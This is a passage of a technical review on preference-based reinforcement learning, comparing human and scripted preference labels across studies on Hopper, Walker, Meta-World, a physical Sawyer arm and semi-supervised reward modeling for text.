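
The scripted teacher probably failed because it compared clips mostly by speed. Hopper's reward also includes a fixed bonus for each step the robot stays up, but two clips of 100 steps both collect the full bonus, so it cancels out of the comparison. A robot lunging forward just before it falls can therefore score higher than one that hops steadily. A person would see the fall coming and prefer the steady hop. If this explanation is right, people have an unusual advantage over the script on this dataset.

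The claim that scripted labels fail is also hard to reconcile with the score of 91.3 in the table's top row. Luu and colleagues describe that row as the labels-only method with scripted answers for the unlabeled pairs. Perhaps "large quantities" meant hundreds of labels rather than the 10,000 pairs in this test.

LiRE's score is also hard to interpret because LiRE normally chooses each question to extend a ranked list, and a fixed set of recorded answers may not contain the comparisons it needs.

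### Human and scripted labels for the same method

Luu and colleagues also ran VOTP with human labels on the seven datasets where they had used scripted labels. They again took labels for the three locomotion datasets from Kim and colleagues, and they collected labels for Meta-World from four people without a robotics background.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
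| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 57.6 ± 7.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |

On the manipulation tasks, human labels worked as well as scripted ones, and VOTP beat the zero reward by 9 to 26 points. This is the best evidence that VOTP's gains don't depend on a perfect teacher. These tasks may suit human labelers because it is easy to see whether, for example, a door has opened.

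Walker2d's medium-expert data are the exception. The score drops by 17 points to 90.8, which is below the 100.7 that a zero reward gets on the same data. The drop is about five times its standard error. The expert's gait and the partly trained policy's may both look competent, and a person who prefers the partly trained one because it is slower or smoother will steer the policy away from the expert. The score comes from the simulator's reward, so it can't be used to tell such a preference from a labeling mistake.

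Luu and colleagues report only VOTP in this comparison. The table shows that VOTP still works with human labels, but without results for the labels-only baseline or SURF on the same human answers, we can't tell how much of its lead over other methods remains. The spread is between training runs, so it may be a poor guide to how much results would differ from one person to another.

Recorded human labels would allow a more direct test of pseudo-labels. Kim and colleagues' data include up to 500 answers per dataset, and Yuan and colleagues' Uni-RLHF (2024), a platform and benchmark suite for learning from human feedback, is another possible source. An experimenter could give SURF ten of the 500 answers, have it label the other 490 pairs, and count how often its labels match the human answers. If 90% matched, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. Luu and colleagues' accuracy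 figures for VOTP's pseudo-labels measure agreement with the scripted teacher, not with people.

### How often people agree with the script

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured this agreement on a simulated Walker that had to learn to stand, walk and run. The reward model used REED, which also learns from unlabeled steps. Each task had ten feedback sessions. In each session, a crowd judged 200 pairs of clips, and each training run used 100 of those pairs. Each pair was judged by fifty people, and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

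The robot had learned nothing about any task before the first session, so the crowd judged the same clips for all three tasks. The table shows how often the crowd's labels matched the scripted teacher's in that session, and each policy's return as a fraction of SAC's at the same point in training.

| Task | Labels that match | After one session: crowd | After one session: script | After ten sessions: crowd | After ten sessions: script |
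|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Running | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels differed from the scripted teacher's 25% to 42% of the time, well above the 10% of labels flipped in B-Pref, but a mismatch isn't always a mistake. The crowd often called ties, and every tie counts as a mismatch because the scripted teacher never rated two clips exactly equal.

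Those ties may even have helped. With 100 labels, policies trained on the crowd's labels did better than those trained on the scripted teacher's on all three tasks, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to the crowd's weaker preferences. B-Pref's simulated ties had a similar effect. But each policy had trained for only 20,000 steps with its new reward at that stage, so a ratio of 1.01 for running means that the robot ran about as poorly as SAC did at the same point.

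Policies trained on human labels and on the scripted teacher's labels performed almost equally until the last session, when those trained on the scripted teacher's labels did better on every task, most of all on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once all the clips resemble the target behaviour. Agreement within the crowd still increased. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for unanimity, rose from about 0.1 in the first session to 0.45 in the last.

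People agreed with one another more, but the policies trained on their labels fell behind. They may have agreed on something that the formula doesn't reward. The policy that learned to walk from their labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. People may also judge a clip by where it is heading rather than by the reward collected so far. For example, a robot that starts upright and slowly topples may collect more reward over a clip than one that gets up from the floor, but many people would prefer the one that got up. A vote on the finished policies would help separate such differences in taste from errors.

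A single person's labels would be noisier than these majority-vote labels, because voting removes individual mistakes when most people prefer the same clip. If each of 50 people independently picks the worse of two clips 25% of the time, the chance that at least half of them make that mistake is about 0.01%. Voting helps less when the crowd is almost evenly split, and in the first session the crowd had only a weak preference on most pairs.

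Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies on the 100 first-session pairs on which people agreed most. For walking, policies scored 0.56 with these pairs, 0.87 with 100 random pairs and 0.49 with the 100 most disputed pairs. Random pairs also did better for standing, but the difference for running was within the spread. Pairs with an obvious preference are evidently a poor training set on their own. SURF's pseudo-labels also favour such pairs, but SURF uses them in addition to the teacher's labels.

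Other estimates of human error are rougher. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between labelers, a figure that comes from work on language models. If two people each make independent mistakes with probability e, they disagree with probability

2e(1 − e).

This equals 0.25 when e is about 0.15, so two people who disagree on a quarter of pairs might each mislabel only about 15% of them. That error rate is still within the range where Cheng and colleagues found that SURF performed worse than PEBBLE.

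In an early comparison on Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues found that 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. Random errors alone could explain this if about 8% of the human labels were wrong, since each label would then carry 0.6 bits of information. But Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors labeled inconsistently with one another and at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels on some parts of the game. On Qbert, the program trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

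None of these experiments shows whether unlabeled clips help when people label the rest. Metcalf and colleagues trained every preference-based policy with REED, so they had no baseline trained on labels alone. Their study does show that a method's ranking under a scripted teacher is less reliable late in training, when all the clips are fairly good.

### Sixteen people and two pendulums

Muslimani and Taylor compared SDP, which first trains the reward model to give random behaviour zero reward, with PEBBLE as a baseline. Sixteen people took part, and each provided the labels for one run of each method. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 labels per run, and twelve taught the same skill to a pole on a moving cart, with 48 labels per run. Three people did both tasks.

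SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either its final score or its average score over training. On the cart task, it did about as well with human labels as with labels from a simulated teacher. These results are consistent with those from simulation, where adding SDP to four preference-based methods produced a significant gain in 23 of 36 combinations of method and task and a significant loss in none.

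Muslimani and Taylor deliberately chose easy tasks that needed few labels, and added the cart because the pendulum proved very simple. Their instructions advised participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, and to treat rapid full circles as usually worse than hardly moving. Such advice reduces errors, but it also brings people's answers closer to a formula. Agreement with a simulated teacher would probably be lower on tasks that nobody can describe so precisely, which are the tasks preference learning is meant for.

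Muslimani and Taylor found no significant effect of gender, age, education or background in computer science, but the groups were too small to rule one out. On the pendulum, participants with a computer science background reached an average final score of 642 with SDP, compared with 328 for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Twelve of the 16 participants worked in AI or machine learning.

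Answering also took up little of a teacher's time in the study. For the cart, each person gave 96 answers across the two runs. If each took ten seconds, enough to watch two two-second clips and choose, answering took 16 minutes of a session that lasted 60 to 90. Instructions, a practice round and a questionnaire took part of the rest, and waiting for the robot to train probably took much of it. Halving the number of labels would have saved about eight minutes. When learning is online and the teacher has to stay, fewer feedback sessions may save more time than fewer labels.

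Marta and colleagues also tested SEQUEL, which interpolates between labeled clips, with human users. They used a simulated robot moving among people, a setting where the reward is hard to write down and human judgment is most needed. Muslimani and Taylor's survey does not give the number of participants in that experiment, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is.

### A physical arm

Luu and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical Sawyer arm, the robot that Meta-World simulates. Its two tasks were to lift a banana from a plate and to pull open a drawer, with the banana and drawer starting in random positions. An operator steered the arm by keyboard to record demonstrations, half of which succeeded. The paper's main text gives 50 demonstrations for each task, but its appendix gives 40 for the banana task.

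A human teacher then compared pairs of 16-step (1.6-second) clips, giving five labels for the banana task and ten for the drawer task. VOTP and the labels-only baseline both learned from these labels. VOTP also used pseudo-labels for 2,000 unlabeled pairs in the banana task and 3,000 in the drawer task. A third policy imitated the demonstrations. Each policy had ten trials per task.

| Successes in ten trials | Lifting a banana | Opening a drawer |
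|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2 | 4 |
| Labels alone | 5 | 5 |
| VOTP | 8 | 7 |

Ten trials are too few to establish VOTP's lead over labels alone. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.35 for the banana and 0.65 for the drawer, by Fisher's exact test. Pooling the two tasks gives 15 successes against 10 in 20 trials each, and the probability is still 0.19. If the true success rates on the banana were 80% and 50%, an experiment would need about 40 trials per method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only VOTP's 8 to 2 lead over imitation on the banana is unlikely to be luck, with a probability of about 0.02.

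The pattern still matches the simulations, and the learned rewards suggest a reason for it. Luu and colleagues plotted the predicted rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at each task. On the failed banana attempt, the labels-only model gave high rewards from step 11 to step 20, while VOTP's model kept the rewards well below those for the successful attempt. In the example they show, the labels-only policy grasped the banana and let it go without lifting it.

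With so few answers, one wrong label could have mattered, but VOTP's threshold of 0.6 gives some protection. If one clip in an unlabeled pair looks like the labeled successes and the other like the failures, five correct labels can give the pair a score of 1. If one label is wrong, four count for the right answer and one against it, so the score is at most 0.6 and barely passes. A wrong pseudo-label would need at least four wrong labels. One wrong label is therefore more likely to leave VOTP with too few pseudo-labels than with many false ones.

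Luu and colleagues didn't run SURF on the arm. They also don't report results for a policy that imitated only the successful demonstrations. That baseline would have needed no preference comparisons, because the operator would have known which attempts succeeded. Beating it would be better evidence that the preference labels were worth collecting. Repeating the experiment with another five labels would also help, because ten trials of one trained policy can't show how much the result depends on which clips the teacher judged.

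### A larger test, on text

Much more human preference data is available for language models than for robots. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same procedure as SURF to text, without the cropping. Its method, SSRM, repeatedly pseudo-labels data, filters the labels by confidence and retrains the model. He, Wang and colleagues report that SSRM significantly improved reward models of several configurations and could match a model trained on the same amount of fully labeled data.

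If pseudo-labels can replace that many real ones, the basic idea works outside simulation, with labels that are noisier than those computed from a formula. Later methods, such as SSPO (Lee and colleagues) and PerSPL (Xu and colleagues), have extended it, though PerSPL's initial losses for some users show that pseudo-labels can also do harm on text.

There are good reasons to doubt that SSRM's success carries over to robot clips. A language model has already learned a great deal about text before it sees a preference label, so its first guesses can be mostly right. SURF's reward networks start from random weights and learn only from the labels. VOTP is closer to SSRM because it uses a pretrained video network, S3D, and it was also the method that did well with ten human labels on Hopper. But S3D was trained on videos of people, whereas a language model is pretrained on the same kind of material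 that it later evaluates.

Preference datasets for language models are also larger, often containing tens of thousands of comparisons, so even a tenth of one provides thousands of human labels. Researchers can set some of these aside to check the pseudo-labels, but a robot experiment with ten labels has too few to do this.

SSRM also works with a fixed collection of text, while a robot learning online keeps changing the clips its reward model must score. He and colleagues claim parity for the reward model itself, but on Hopper a policy can fail even when its reward model ranks clips well.
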